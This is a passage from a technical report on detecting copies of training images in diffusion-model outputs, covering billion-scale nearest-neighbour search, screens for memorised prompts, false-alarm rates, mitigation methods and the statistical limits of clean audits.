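Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, proved that distances bunch together under much weaker conditions. The nearest and farthest points become almost equally distant from a query if Var(D) / E(D)² approaches zero as dimensions are added, where D is the distance from the query to a random point. They saw the effect in simulations with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. But they identified an exception that covers copy detection. A stored point that matches the query exactly or almost exactly stands out from the rest however many dimensions there are.

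### The known lower bounds

In the worst case, indexing the training set with a k-d tree does little to speed up exact search in high dimensions. The search time grows like n^(1 − 1/d) for n points in d dimensions, apart from a factor of d. For 2 billion points, n^(1 − 1/d) is about 45,000 in 2 dimensions, 12 percent of n in 10 dimensions and 96 percent of n in 512. Bringmann (2021), in *Fine-Grained Complexity Theory*, explains why no index is likely to do much better in the worst case.

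The proof uses lists of zeros and ones. Given two sets of such lists, all of length d, the orthogonal vectors problem is to decide whether some list a from the first set and some list b from the second have no position where both contain a 1. Trying all pairs takes time proportional to the square of the number of lists, and researchers commonly assume that no method is substantially faster. Bringmann turns each list a into a point with coordinates pᵢ = 1 + 2aᵢ, and each list b into a point with coordinates qᵢ = 2 − 2bᵢ. The coordinates differ by 3 where both lists contain a 1 and by 1 everywhere else, so

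‖p − q‖² = d + 8 × (number of positions where both lists contain a 1)

Two lists with no shared 1 give points at distance √d, and all other pairs are farther apart. A fast nearest-neighbour index would therefore solve the orthogonal vectors problem quickly. So if the assumption holds, no index that takes polynomial time to build can answer every exact query in time proportional to n^0.99, or to any other power of n with an exponent below 1.

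This bound matters less for copy detection than it seems to, because the hard cases in the proof are near ties. In 512 dimensions, the program would have to tell a distance of √512 from one of √520, a difference of 0.8 percent. *Hardness of Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Rubinstein, 2018) extended the bound to approximate answers, but only those very close to the true nearest distance. Real copies can be much easier to distinguish from new images. The copied Lotz portrait was about ten times closer to its original than the new Obama portrait was to any training image.

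With a gap that wide, the search can return any image within twice the nearest distance, because only the original is that close. Rubinstein cites an algorithm with this tolerance that answers N queries against N points in about N^(8/7) steps, or N^(1/7) per query. For 2 billion images, N^(1/7) is about 21, though the formula leaves out constants and the length of the embeddings. *Lower Bounds for Oblivious Near-Neighbor Search* (2019) also states that such a gap lets a search avoid the curse of dimensionality.

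Researchers have proved much less without such assumptions. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) includes the unproved conjecture that fast exact search requires more memory than any polynomial in n. The 2019 paper proves a lower bound roughly proportional to d for indexes that also allow fast updates, but this is exponentially below what known algorithms achieve.

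### How approximate search works

Approximate search examines only a tiny part of the collection, so it is not guaranteed to find the nearest image. Most large systems use clustered lists or a neighbour graph to choose which images to examine, and compressed codes to speed up the comparisons.

To build clustered lists, a program sorts the embeddings into clusters and records the centre of each. For a new image, it finds the closest centres and compares the image only with the members of those clusters. If 2 billion images form 2 million clusters of about 1,000, searching 100 clusters takes about 100,000 comparisons. Finding the closest of the 2 million centres then takes more work than comparing the images, so large systems build a second index for the centres. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RaBitQ-SSD*, measured the benefit of this second index on about 100 million images. Checking all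 96,422 centres took 62 of the 66 milliseconds per search, and indexing them cut the whole search to 2.8 milliseconds.

A neighbour graph links each image to several dozen others, mostly similar ones. The search starts at some image, follows links to images closer to the query, and stops when it finds none closer. This usually works well, but Indyk and Xu constructed collections on which popular graph indexes fail (*Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, 2023). On some of them, the search had to visit at least a tenth of the points before it found any of the nearest neighbours. They also proved that one index, DiskANN, is fast on any collection of low intrinsic dimension if it uses a slower method to build its graph.

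Comparing images takes less computation if their embeddings are stored as compressed codes. A common method called product quantization splits an embedding of 512 numbers into 64 pieces of 8. For each piece, the program keeps a list of 256 typical patterns and stores only the closest pattern's position in the list, which takes one byte. When a new image arrives, the program computes the distance from each of its pieces to each typical pattern for that piece. It can then estimate the distance to any stored image by looking up 64 of these values and adding them.

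RaBitQ, the method that Xu and colleagues built on, keeps one bit per number, so an embedding of 512 numbers also takes 64 bytes. It subtracts the cluster centre from the embedding, rotates the result at random and stores only the sign of each coordinate. Because the errors of many coordinates average out, the error in the estimated cosine similarity shrinks like 1/√d as the dimension d grows, and for 512 numbers it is typically about 0.03. The method also bounds the error, so the program can skip any image whose smallest plausible distance exceeds the best distances found so far. It reads more precise data from disk only for the remaining candidates.

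Compression can go much further if some errors are acceptable. Webster and colleagues searched LAION-2B for duplicates using codes of only four bytes per image, which took several days on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. A fixed threshold didn't work on such coarse codes because an image's distance to its own code isn't zero. Instead, they counted two images as duplicates if one image's distance to the other's code was within 1 percent of its distance to its own code. The search found roughly 700 million duplicates, but about 9 percent of them, or some 60 million, were wrong.

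### Speed at a billion images

By 2018, researchers could search a billion items in a few milliseconds. In *Revisiting the Inverted Indices for Billion-Scale Approximate Nearest Neighbors* (2018), a system with 16-byte codes ranked the true nearest neighbour first in 45 percent of searches and among the top 100 in 95 percent. A check can therefore use the codes to shortlist 100 images, then compare the generated image with their full embeddings. It can also compare pixels at 257 crop positions per shortlisted image, because that takes only about 2 × 10^10 multiply-adds, a fiftieth of the work of scanning all the embeddings.

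Later systems moved most of the data from memory to solid-state disks, which cost far less per byte. *SPANN* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) kept the cluster centres in memory and the lists on disk. Xu and colleagues also kept part of each code in memory, so the program could rule out most images without reading the disk.

| System | Items searched | Memory | Share of true neighbours found | Speed |
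|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-byte codes, 2018 | 1 billion | about 22 gigabytes | 95% (nearest one, within the top 100) | 3.3 milliseconds per search |
| SPANN, 2021 | 1 billion | 32 gigabytes, plus disk | 90% | about 1 millisecond per search |
| RaBitQ-SSD, 2026 | 1 billion | not listed separately | 95% | 3,004 searches per second |
| RaBitQ-SSD, 2026 | 10 billion | 545 gigabytes, plus 10.24 terabytes of disk | 90% | 3,210 searches per second |
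| RaBitQ-SSD, 2026 | 10 billion | 545 gigabytes, plus 10.24 terabytes of disk | 95% | 2,226 searches per second |

The last three rows are for image embeddings of 1,024 numbers on a single server with 32 processor cores. Rows from different systems are only roughly comparable because the machines and data differ. The organisers of a 2021 competition addressed this problem by running entries on standard hardware (*Results of the NeurIPS'21 Challenge on Billion-Scale Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, 2022).

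Such a search slows little as the collection grows. When Xu and colleagues enlarged theirs from 100,000 images to 10 billion, the number of searches per second fell by less than a factor of five. Each search of the 10 billion read less than a millionth of the data on the disk. Interpolating between their results for 1 billion and 10 billion images gives about 2,700 searches per second for 2 billion images at 95 percent, or over 200 million a day. At one byte per number, the data would take up 2 terabytes on disk, and the index would take up about 110 gigabytes of memory.

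A less efficient setup can be far slower. Webster and colleagues say a search of LAION's own index takes 50 to 100 milliseconds when the program reads the index from disk as needed.

### What happens when the search misses a match

Missing one match matters more in a copy check than in a shopping site's recommendations, because that match may be the only evidence that the output is a copy. A reviewer can easily spot a wrong match by comparing the two pictures, but a missed match leaves nothing to compare. If 1,000 of a million generated images are near copies and the index finds 95 percent of their originals, the check misses 50 copies.

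The actual loss may well be smaller, because these percentages describe ordinary searches, in which the nearest images are often almost equally far away. A near copy lies much closer to its original than to anything else, so the two usually fall into the same cluster. Clustered lists can do badly on unusual queries, but this is less of a concern here because a near copy is by definition like something in the collection. *ParlayANN* (2023) reports that methods without graphs lost much of their accuracy on queries unlike the stored data, while graph methods still found at least 80 percent of the neighbours. Duplicates give the search more chances to find a match, but they tend to lie in the same cluster, so a search that misses one may miss them all.

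The embedding usually misses more copies than the index. Out of 1,000 altered copies like those in Dombrowski and colleagues' test, SSCD would miss 513 even with an exact search, and an index that finds 95 percent of matches would miss about 24 more. In Xu and colleagues' results for 10 billion images, raising the share of matches the index finds from 90 to 95 percent takes about 44 percent more server time. That seems worthwhile, but a better embedding would help much more.

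### From 122,825 images to 2 billion

Dombrowski and colleagues also timed their detector, LCMem, which makes exact comparisons between embeddings of 512 numbers. Checking eight images at once against 122,825 celebrity photographs took 10.5 milliseconds on one A100, or 1.3 milliseconds per image. If the time grew in proportion to the size of the collection, searching 2 billion images would take about 21 seconds for each generated image.

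That figure is almost certainly much too high. Comparing eight embeddings with 122,825 others takes 500 million multiply-adds, which an A100 can finish in a few microseconds. Reading the stored embeddings from the chip's memory takes about 0.1 milliseconds. Nearly all of the 10.5 milliseconds must be spent on other work, presumably embedding the eight images and starting the computation. The time for that work doesn't grow with the collection.

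For 2 billion images, an exact scan has to read 2 terabytes of embeddings. An A100 reads about 2 terabytes per second, so reading them takes about one second of chip time, however many generated images the program checks in the same pass. With a batch of eight, that is 0.13 seconds per image. With several hundred, arithmetic becomes the limit, at about 7 milliseconds per image. An A100 holds at most 80 gigabytes, so storing all the embeddings would take 26 chips. Together they could check up to 4,000 images per second, or about 1,000 at a quarter of their peak speed. A large company could therefore scan the whole training set for each generated image, even though high dimension rules out a fast exact index.

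Accuracy is harder to maintain than speed as the training set grows, because a larger set contains closer lookalikes. When Dombrowski and colleagues searched their full training sets instead of smaller samples, the chance that an altered copy scored higher than a new image fell from 87.4 to 85.8 percent. LAION-2B is about 16,000 times larger than the largest of these sets.

### Searching compared with generating

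Stable Diffusion's first network has 890 million parameters and uses nearly all of them at every position of a grid with at least 64 positions. One pass therefore takes at least 0.05 trillion multiply-adds, and probably closer to 0.3 trillion because many layers work on finer grids. Generating an image in 25 steps, each run with and without the prompt, takes roughly 15 to 20 trillion multiply-adds. An exact scan of 2 billion embeddings takes 1 trillion, so it would add about 5 to 7 percent to the computation for each image.

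Approximate search adds far less. At peak speed, an A100 could make at most about 10 such pictures per second, so one server that runs 2,700 searches per second could check the output of more than 250 of these chips. Embedding the pictures adds little, since LCMem's 1.3 milliseconds per image includes that step.

Newer generators vary too much for a single comparison. Many are far larger, so the search takes less computation relative to generation. Others need only a few passes, and a one-pass version of the first Stable Diffusion would take about as much computation as the exact scan. Even then, an approximate search would be a small part of the total.

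False alarms can add more computation than the search. If a filter wrongly rejects a share ρ of new images, the service has to generate 1/(1 − ρ) images for each one it delivers. At 5 percent, this adds about 5 percent to the computation for generation, as much as the exact scan does. LCMem had to reject 90 percent of new images to catch nearly all altered copies on three of the collections, and at that rate generation takes ten times as much computation.

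Checking is therefore no longer too expensive for a large service that uses embeddings. Comparing pixels across the whole collection is still too expensive. Even with embeddings, checking is often too expensive for small operators because most of the cost is fixed. A site that makes a thousand pictures a day needs the same 2-terabyte index as one that makes 200 million. *Hybrid GPU-CPU Retrieval for Personalized Search at Ultra-Large Scale* (2026) describes a commercial system in which storage, rather than search speed, determined how many machines the operator needed. The operator planned for three full copies of the index in different regions, and keeping them on accelerator chips cost about four times as much as keeping them on ordinary servers.

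The search is even harder for somebody who runs an open model at home. Stable Diffusion's network takes up 1.8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the embeddings of its source collection are about a thousand times larger.

### Building the index and keeping the images

Somebody has to embed the whole collection before the first search. At LCMem's 1.3 milliseconds per image, embedding 2 billion images would take one A100 about 30 days, or 30 A100s about one day, plus the time to load and decode the images. LAION computed CLIP embeddings while assembling its collection, but CLIP is poor at recognising copies.

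Indexing the embeddings takes less time. Xu and colleagues indexed a billion images in 9.2 hours on their server, including 5.2 hours to assign the images to clusters. DiskANN took 45.6 hours on the same machine, and its graph and embeddings filled 4.1 terabytes of disk, compared with 0.6 terabytes for Xu and colleagues' index. *ParlayANN* reports building graph indexes of a billion items in about 10 hours. Even the slowest of these builds is short compared with the months a developer might use the index.

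A developer must also update the index when it trains on new pictures, by embedding them and adding them to the lists or the graph. After enough additions, the old clusters no longer fit the data well. If a photographer asks the developer to delete a picture from the training set, the existing model may still reproduce it. The developer has to keep at least the picture's embedding in the index until it retires that model, or the check will miss the copies that the photographer objects to.

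A first search needs only the embeddings, but confirming a suspected copy requires seeing the original, and switching to a new embedding network requires processing every picture again. LAION distributed only links to pictures, so a developer that didn't keep its downloads may find that some of the originals have disappeared from the web.

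## Running a check on every output of a live service

A service that makes 100 million pictures a day makes about 1,200 a second. At 2,700 searches a second, one well-equipped server could compare that day's pictures with a training set of 2 billion images in about ten hours. Deciding what to do with the results while users wait is harder.

Suppose a program measures how strongly the model reacts to each prompt during generation. This screen needs no access to the training images. If the reaction looks suspicious, the program searches the training set for the generated picture's nearest neighbour. If it finds a close match, it aligns the two pictures and compares them in detail. It can then release the generated picture, discard it and generate another, or hold it for a person to look at.

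Screening pictures before searching for copies is useful mainly because a screen's errors differ from those of a search, so a picture flagged by both is more likely to be a copy than one flagged by only one. Screening also saves time. If only 1 percent of pictures look suspicious, the server needs six minutes a day for searches instead of ten hours, although ten hours is also feasible.

### Agreement between seeds

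Different seeds normally produce different images from the same prompt, but when a prompt leads the model to a memorised image (a "memorised prompt"), nearly every seed produces that image. Carlini and colleagues used this to find copies by generating 500 images per prompt, but commercial services typically generate about four.

In *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 500 memorised prompts for the first Stable Diffusion and 2,000 ordinary ones. They set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the ordinary prompts. Comparing the pixels of four finished pictures caught 29 percent of the memorised prompts. Comparing their SSCD embeddings instead caught 53 percent, probably because embeddings tolerate the colour changes in partial copies. Drawing 32 pictures instead of four hardly helped.

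If a service already generates four pictures per prompt, the only extra work is comparing them. If it generates one, it has to generate at least one more. Outsiders can use this screen too, since it requires only the finished pictures.

### The pull of the prompt

Wen and colleagues' own screen is the size of the difference between the denoiser's noise estimates with and without the prompt. If x̂ is the clean image that the network expects, its noise estimate is (x′ − √a · x̂) / √(1 − a), so

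estimate with prompt − estimate without = √(a / (1 − a)) × (x̂ without prompt − x̂ with prompt)

The prompt's pull is therefore proportional to the distance between the images the network predicts with and without the prompt. At the start of generation, a caption that belongs to a single photograph moves the ideal denoiser's estimate from the average of the whole training set to that photograph. An ordinary caption moves it only to an average of many images, which is closer to the overall average. If ordinary captions account for 10 percent of the variance between images, a unique caption's pull is about √10 times as strong, or roughly triple.

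Wen and colleagues detected 76 percent of the memorised prompts by measuring the pull at the first of 50 steps, using a single seed. This took 0.2 seconds, compared with 9.6 seconds for all 50 steps. Averaging over the first ten steps raised the detection rate to 94 percent. Prompts that led to partial copies often had a somewhat weaker pull, as we would expect, because the parts of the image that vary average out.

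Measuring the pull takes almost no extra computation if the service already computes estimates both with and without the prompt. A generator that runs only with the prompt would need an extra pass.

### Curvature of the probability

A memorised image lies on a narrow peak of the model's probability distribution. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon, Kim and No, 2024) measures how narrow the peak is. For a bell curve with variance v, the curvature (the second derivative of the log-probability) is −1/v, so a peak one tenth as wide has 100 times the curvature. Stable Diffusion's latent space has 16,384 directions, so computing the curvature in each would take far too long.

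Jeon and colleagues show that for a Gaussian distribution, the expected squared length of the score equals minus the sum of the curvatures. The pull is proportional to the difference between two scores, so it partly measures how much the prompt sharpens the distribution. Their own screen multiplies this difference by the change in curvature, which gives the sharpest directions more weight. In a simplified case, if the prompt changes the curvature 3 times as much in one direction as in another, that direction counts 9 times as much in the squared pull and 81 times as much in their screen.

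Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, combine the pull with the angle between it and the score without the prompt. They measure this angle by giving the network pure noise labelled as nearly noise-free. The two tend to point in the same direction when the prompt is memorised.

The table shows results at a 1 percent false-alarm rate on 500 memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 219 for version 2.0 and 500 ordinary prompts. The last row and all the times come from Asthana and Belagiannis, and the other detection rates come from Jeon and colleagues.

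| Screen | Memorised prompts caught, version 1.4 | Version 2.0 | Time for ten prompts, version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agreement, four finished pictures | 8.8% | 11.4% | not measured |
| Pull, first step | 89.6% | 73.9% | 0.4 seconds |
| Pull, through step 50 | 94.8% | 90.4% | not measured |
| Curvature, first step | 90.8% | 74.0% | 5.4 seconds |
| Pull and angle | 93.5% | 79.1% | 1.1 seconds |

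With four seeds, the curvature screen caught 98.2 and 89.5 percent, but it took 19.4 seconds for ten prompts. Following the pull through all 50 steps looks like the best choice for a service that finishes most of its pictures anyway, because it caught the most with one seed and needs no extra passes. The early screens are useful mainly for stopping a suspicious generation before it uses more computing.

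### Why the screens may do worse in practice

The memorised prompts in these tests came from Webster, who chose them with a method that predicts copying from a few passes of the model, according to *MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024). The tests may therefore leave out memorised prompts that give only a weak signal. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because a 1 percent threshold based on 500 ordinary prompts depends on just five of them.

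A newer result is much less favourable. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, used the first-step pull, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, to decide which prompts to treat to prevent copying. For 500 memorised prompts, this selective treatment lowered the average similarity to the training images from 0.549 to 0.348, while treating every prompt lowered it to 0.208. Selective treatment therefore achieved only 59 percent of the reduction from treating every prompt, which suggests that the screen missed about four in ten memorised prompts.

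Searching for prompts with a strong pull does find copies outside Webster's list. Hong and colleagues changed the words of a prompt one at a time to strengthen its pull, then searched the web for the resulting pictures and had people verify the matches. They collected 3,000 memorised prompts for the first Stable Diffusion this way, without using its training data. This shows that a strong pull often leads to a copy, but it doesn't show how many copies come from prompts with a weak pull.

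A narrow peak can also occur without memorisation. Every correct picture of the Japanese flag has a red disc on a white field, so a model that has learned the flag properly will have a narrow peak there too. In *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, Kim and Lee (2026) address this by subtracting the curvature of a model that has learned less, such as an earlier version of the same model. The narrowness that remains should come from overfitting. Their method also shows which part of a picture the model has copied, and was more accurate at this than an earlier method based on attention.

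### Loss curvature as a warning during training

Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, study the curvature of the training loss instead of the probability. They measure how sharply the denoising error bends as the input image changes. At intervals during training, they compare the average for the training images with the average for validation images, which the model hasn't trained on:

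gap = |training average − validation average| / training average

The first experiment used models trained on 128 and 10,240 small greyscale faces. The two averages stayed close together at first, then separated when copying began to accelerate. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap between them passes a chosen limit, without generating thousands of pictures at every check. In a second experiment, on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet photographs, the error on validation images kept falling throughout training, so it did not indicate copying.

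The gap may reveal copying only after it has begun. On ImageNet the gap peaked at around 100,000 steps, when most of the models were already copying, so a developer would have to choose a limit well below the peak. The gap also can't be used to screen individual outputs, because once the model was copying heavily, the curvature at a training image didn't predict how often the model reproduced that image.

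### How many alarms are right

Suppose the service generates 100 million pictures a day and one in a million is a near copy of a training image. The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, since nobody has published a rate for a current service. A check that catches 95 percent of copies and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of new pictures would catch 95 copies a day and miss 5. It would also flag about 100,000 new pictures, so only about one in 1,050 flagged pictures would be a copy.

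In general, if p is the share of pictures that are copies, r the share of copies caught and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The next table changes one number at a time, except in the last row.

| Change from the example | Copies caught per day | Copies released | New pictures flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
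| 1 million pictures a day | about 1 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| One copy per thousand pictures | 95,000 | 5,000 | 99,900 | 49% |
| 50% of copies caught | 50 | 50 | 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 99.9% of copies caught | 99.9 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% false alarms | 95 | 5 | 1 million | 1 in 10,500 |
| One false alarm per million | 95 | 5 | 100 | 49% |
| 69.6% caught, 5% false alarms | 70 | 30 | 5 million | 1 in 72,000 |

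When copies are rare, catching more of them hardly changes the share of flagged images that are copies. For about half the flagged images to be copies, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the rate of copying. None of the tests of screening tools comes close to measuring a false-alarm rate as low as one in a million.

The last row uses results for LCMem, the detector by Dombrowski and colleagues, on heavily altered copies. LCMem would probably catch a larger share of the copies that generators actually produce, but with a 5 percent false alarm rate, almost every flag would still be wrong.

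Combining a screen with a search can help a great deal if their mistakes are independent. Suppose a screen catches 94.8 percent of copies with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and a search of the pictures it flags then catches 95 percent of the copies among them, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Together they catch 90 of the 100 copies and wrongly flag about 1,000 new pictures, so about one flagged picture in 12 is a copy. But a simple logo or a picture of a national flag could cause a false alarm in both. In the worst case, the screen flags every new picture that the search would wrongly flag, so adding it removes none of the search's false alarms and misses some copies.

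The number of wrong flags matters most if people have to review them. At ten seconds each, 100,000 flags a day take 278 hours to review, or about 35 eight-hour shifts. Users won't wait for that, so a large service would have to handle most flags automatically and leave only samples or disputed cases to reviewers. If the service only generates a new image in response to a flag, 100,000 wrong flags add 0.1 percent to the computation used for generation.

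### Drawing again

A filter that rejects a share ρ of new pictures needs, on average, 1/(1 − ρ) draws for each picture it accepts, so catching more copies with LCMem takes many more draws.

| New pictures rejected | Draws per accepted picture | Altered copies caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 69.6% on average |
| 50% | 2 | roughly 83% |
| 90% | 10 | 92.3% to 99.7% on four of five collections |

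The middle figure is an estimate. Dombrowski and colleagues report that raising rejection from 5 to 50 percent added 13 points when LCMem had to recognise a person in a different photograph, and that copy detection improved at the same rate. The exception in the last row is a set of skin lesion photographs.

The service can save some of this work by rejecting pictures before they are finished. LCMem can process an unfinished latent image directly. In a test on celebrity faces, it matched at least 99.5 percent of pictures to their final version after 20 of 32 steps. If the service stopped every rejected picture at that point, ten draws would take as much computing as 6.6 finished pictures. The test compared each unfinished picture only with its own final version, so it is still unknown how accurate early rejection would be against a whole training set.

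Drawing again works badly for the prompts that need it most. Suppose a prompt produces a copy in 90 percent of draws, and the filter catches 95 percent of copies. If the service keeps drawing until a picture passes, the chance that it finally releases a copy is

0.9 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.31

If the service refuses the request after the first flag, the chance of releasing a copy is 4.5 percent. If it redraws after every flag, a prompt that always produces a copy will get one released after an average of 20 draws. In the example of 100 million pictures, if all the copies came from prompts like the first, a service that redraws would release about 34 copies a day instead of 5.

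This calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent from draw to draw. A filter that recognises a photograph once will probably recognise it again, so the true figure should be lower. A service should still limit the number of draws and, once it reaches the limit, refuse the request or change how it generates the picture.

### Steering away from known images

A generator can also avoid copies while it is making an image. *ProCreate, Don't Reproduce! Propulsive Energy Diffusion for Creative Generation* (Lu, Teehan and Ren, 2024) describes a method, ProCreate, that starts with a set of reference images. At each step, it predicts the finished picture and finds the reference image with the most similar embedding. It then changes the noisy picture in the direction that reduces that similarity fastest.

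The prediction is poor while the picture is mostly noise, so ProCreate can run several extra denoising steps to look ahead. These steps make it slow. On an A100, one picture took 3.1 seconds with no look-ahead steps, 18.5 with one and 37.0 with five. Lu and colleagues used five in their main tests.

In a test that compared 9,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 12 million of its training images, ProCreate reduced the share of close matches by more than half. The pictures' overall statistics also moved slightly closer to those of real images. However, the model could still reproduce a training image when ProCreate's steering was too weak, and the picture deteriorated when it was too strong.

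To save time, Lu and colleagues steered each picture away from only the 10,000 images whose captions were most similar to the prompt. That could leave out the image the model is about to copy, since Somepalli and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion often copied an image other than the one its prompt described. Searching with the finished picture instead of the prompt avoids this problem.

Generating 100 million pictures a day takes about 3,600 A100s at 3.1 seconds each. Steering every picture would raise the time to 37 seconds each and the total to about 43,000 A100s. A service could instead generate pictures normally, check them, and use steering only to regenerate the 100,000 that are flagged, which would take about 43 A100s on top of the 3,600.

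Other methods need no reference images. Wen and colleagues adjust the numbers that represent the prompt until its pull weakens. They can also identify the words that contribute most to the pull, so the service can suggest changing them. Jeon and colleagues change the starting noise instead. Joo and colleagues spread the network's attention more evenly over the words of the prompt, without extra passes. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) steers the image away from the memorised picture and towards a safe alternative.

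These methods tend to reduce quality. Hong and colleagues found that every method they tested made pictures match their prompts less well, and that they could also harm pictures from ordinary prompts. Applying the methods only to flagged prompts limits the damage. In the experiment by Joo and colleagues, a score that predicts human preference fell by 0.129 for the ordinary prompts that the screen wrongly flagged, but by only 0.0065 on average over all ordinary prompts.

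### Filters in commercial services

Midjourney tried to prevent copies of a famous photograph of an Afghan girl by banning prompts that contained the word "Afghan". According to Wen and colleagues, other prompts still produced the picture. Banning a word also blocks every harmless prompt that contains it.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a more elaborate system. ChatGPT could refuse a request or rewrite it, for example by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in general terms. Other programs checked the prompts against blocklists and rules, and image classifiers checked the finished pictures. Here too, the system steered only the second attempt. If a classifier flagged a picture as too sexual, the system resubmitted the prompt and used the classifier to steer the new picture away from such content.

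Some of the techniques OpenAI used to detect offensive pictures could also help to find partial copies. To catch pictures with only a small offensive area, OpenAI trained the classifier on images with a fifth of their area replaced, and ran it on three overlapping parts of each picture. On 64 difficult images, these two changes raised the share caught from 48 to 78 percent.

The safeguards OpenAI lists don't include comparing outputs with the training images. Removing names from prompts could prevent some copies, such as the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, but it wouldn't detect any copies the model still produced. The list describes one service in 2023, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI or other providers do in 2026.

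## What a clean result proves, and which guarantees go further

If a company generates a million pictures, compares each with its whole training set and finds no near copy, it has shown that none of those pictures closely matches a training image under the chosen measure. The model might still produce a copy from a prompt or seed that nobody has tried.

### Zero copies in N pictures

If each picture has a chance p of being a copy, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in N pictures is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

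p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if N independent draws contain no copies, the true rate is below 3/N with 95 percent confidence. For a million pictures, the limit is 3 in a million, so a service that makes 100 million pictures a day could still release 300 copies a day. When OpenAI found no copies among 50,000 pictures from the deduplicated DALL-E 2, the limit was 6 in 100,000. If the check recognises only a share r of copies, the limit becomes 3/(rN), so a check that misses half of them doubles it.

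The draws must also be independent. A company that makes four pictures from each of 250,000 prompts has a million pictures, but a memorised prompt gives much the same copy with nearly every seed. The sample is then equivalent to little more than 250,000 independent draws, and the limit is closer to 12 in a million.

Above all, the rule covers only the kind of prompts that the company sampled. Suppose one prompt in 100 million asks for a particular portrait, and the model copies the original photograph in 90 percent of its attempts. A test on a million random prompts has a 99 percent chance of missing that prompt. It adds very little to the average rate of copying across all prompts, but the person who types it almost always gets a copy. If the woman in the portrait is suddenly in the news, thousands of users may type her name on the same day, and the old sample no longer represents what users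 ask for.

Testing each caption separately takes many more pictures. After 500 clean pictures from one caption, the limit for that caption is 0.6 percent. To test 350,000 captions this way, the company would need 175 million clean pictures, and the limit that holds for all the captions at once would be about 3 percent for each.

### Memorisation without a matching picture

A search for near copies can also miss memorisation that exists in the model's probabilities. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, measured how much more probable an image becomes when the model trains on it:

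Mᵢ = log P(xᵢ | D) − log P(xᵢ | D without xᵢ)

Here D is the training set, and P is the probability that a model trained on D gives to the image xᵢ, averaged over training runs. A score of 10 means that including the image in the training set made it e^10, or about 22,000, times more probable. The estimated scores come from training ten models, each without a different tenth of the data, and repeating this with ten different splits.

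The models were variational autoencoders, which generate images by decoding random numbers. Including one handwritten digit in the training set raised its log-probability from −178 to −97, which multiplied its probability by about 10^35. The higher value was typical of images of the same digit. Memorisation of this kind can be very strong without producing an exact copy. If we read e^−97 as the probability of that exact image, it is only about 10^−42, so the model would practically never output it.

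On photographs of celebrities, the score wasn't strongly related to the result of a nearest-neighbour test, which compared each training image's distance to generated pictures with its distance to new photographs. Images with high scores didn't necessarily look unusual either. In the experiments on digits, high scores appeared before the error on new images diverged from the error on training images, so stopping training early wouldn't prevent all memorisation as measured by this score.

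The score can miss memorisation of duplicated images. If a model only reproduced its training set, removing one of 100 copies of a photograph would lower the photograph's probability by about 1 percent, which gives a score of 0.01. Researchers would have to remove all the copies at once to detect the memorisation. For a large commercial generator, they would also have to train the model many times.

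In March 2026, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, described a subtler effect, which they call structural memorisation. A model can treat training images differently from new ones as a group, whether or not any of its outputs is a copy. They first compared denoising errors:

G = (error on new images − error on training images) / error on training images

If the errors are 1.2 and 1.0, the gap is 20 percent. The measured gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller training sets. It was largest at medium noise levels, where Dodson and colleagues found that copying forms.

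Kaiser and Kollmann then had the network predict the finished picture partway through generation. They compared the prediction's embedding with those of the 20 nearest training images and the 20 nearest new images of the same class. The predictions were more similar to the training images than to the new ones. This difference grew with training time and model size, but the predictions' similarity to new images did not fall.

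A search for near copies would not flag such pictures, because they don't have to be close to any single training image. A comparison with held-out photographs, like the one in the FaceKit audit, is better for finding a general preference. It is still unknown whether the preference leads to copying or reveals private information. The experiments covered only models with class labels, trained on ImageNet and two collections of small images.

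### Who can check

A developer can search its training set only if it kept the images or their embeddings. If the set is public, anyone who can afford the server can run the search. Otherwise, outsiders have to trust the developer's report or an auditor given access by the developer.

A hospital can check a generator against its own patients' scans before releasing it, but outsiders can't repeat the check because the scans are private. Sharing embeddings instead may not help, since an embedding that distinguishes one patient's anatomy from another's could also identify the patient.

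A photographer who suspects copying can compare the generator's output with her own photographs, without needing the training set. A match as close as the Lotz portrait would be strong evidence that the model was trained on her photograph or a copy of it. If she finds no match, she has learned little, because she can't try every prompt.

### Whether an output depends on a particular image

She may also want to know whether a generated picture depends on her photographs even if it doesn't resemble them. The direct test is to retrain the model without her photographs and generate the picture again from the same starting noise. Testing each image in a collection of a million this way would mean retraining the model a million times.

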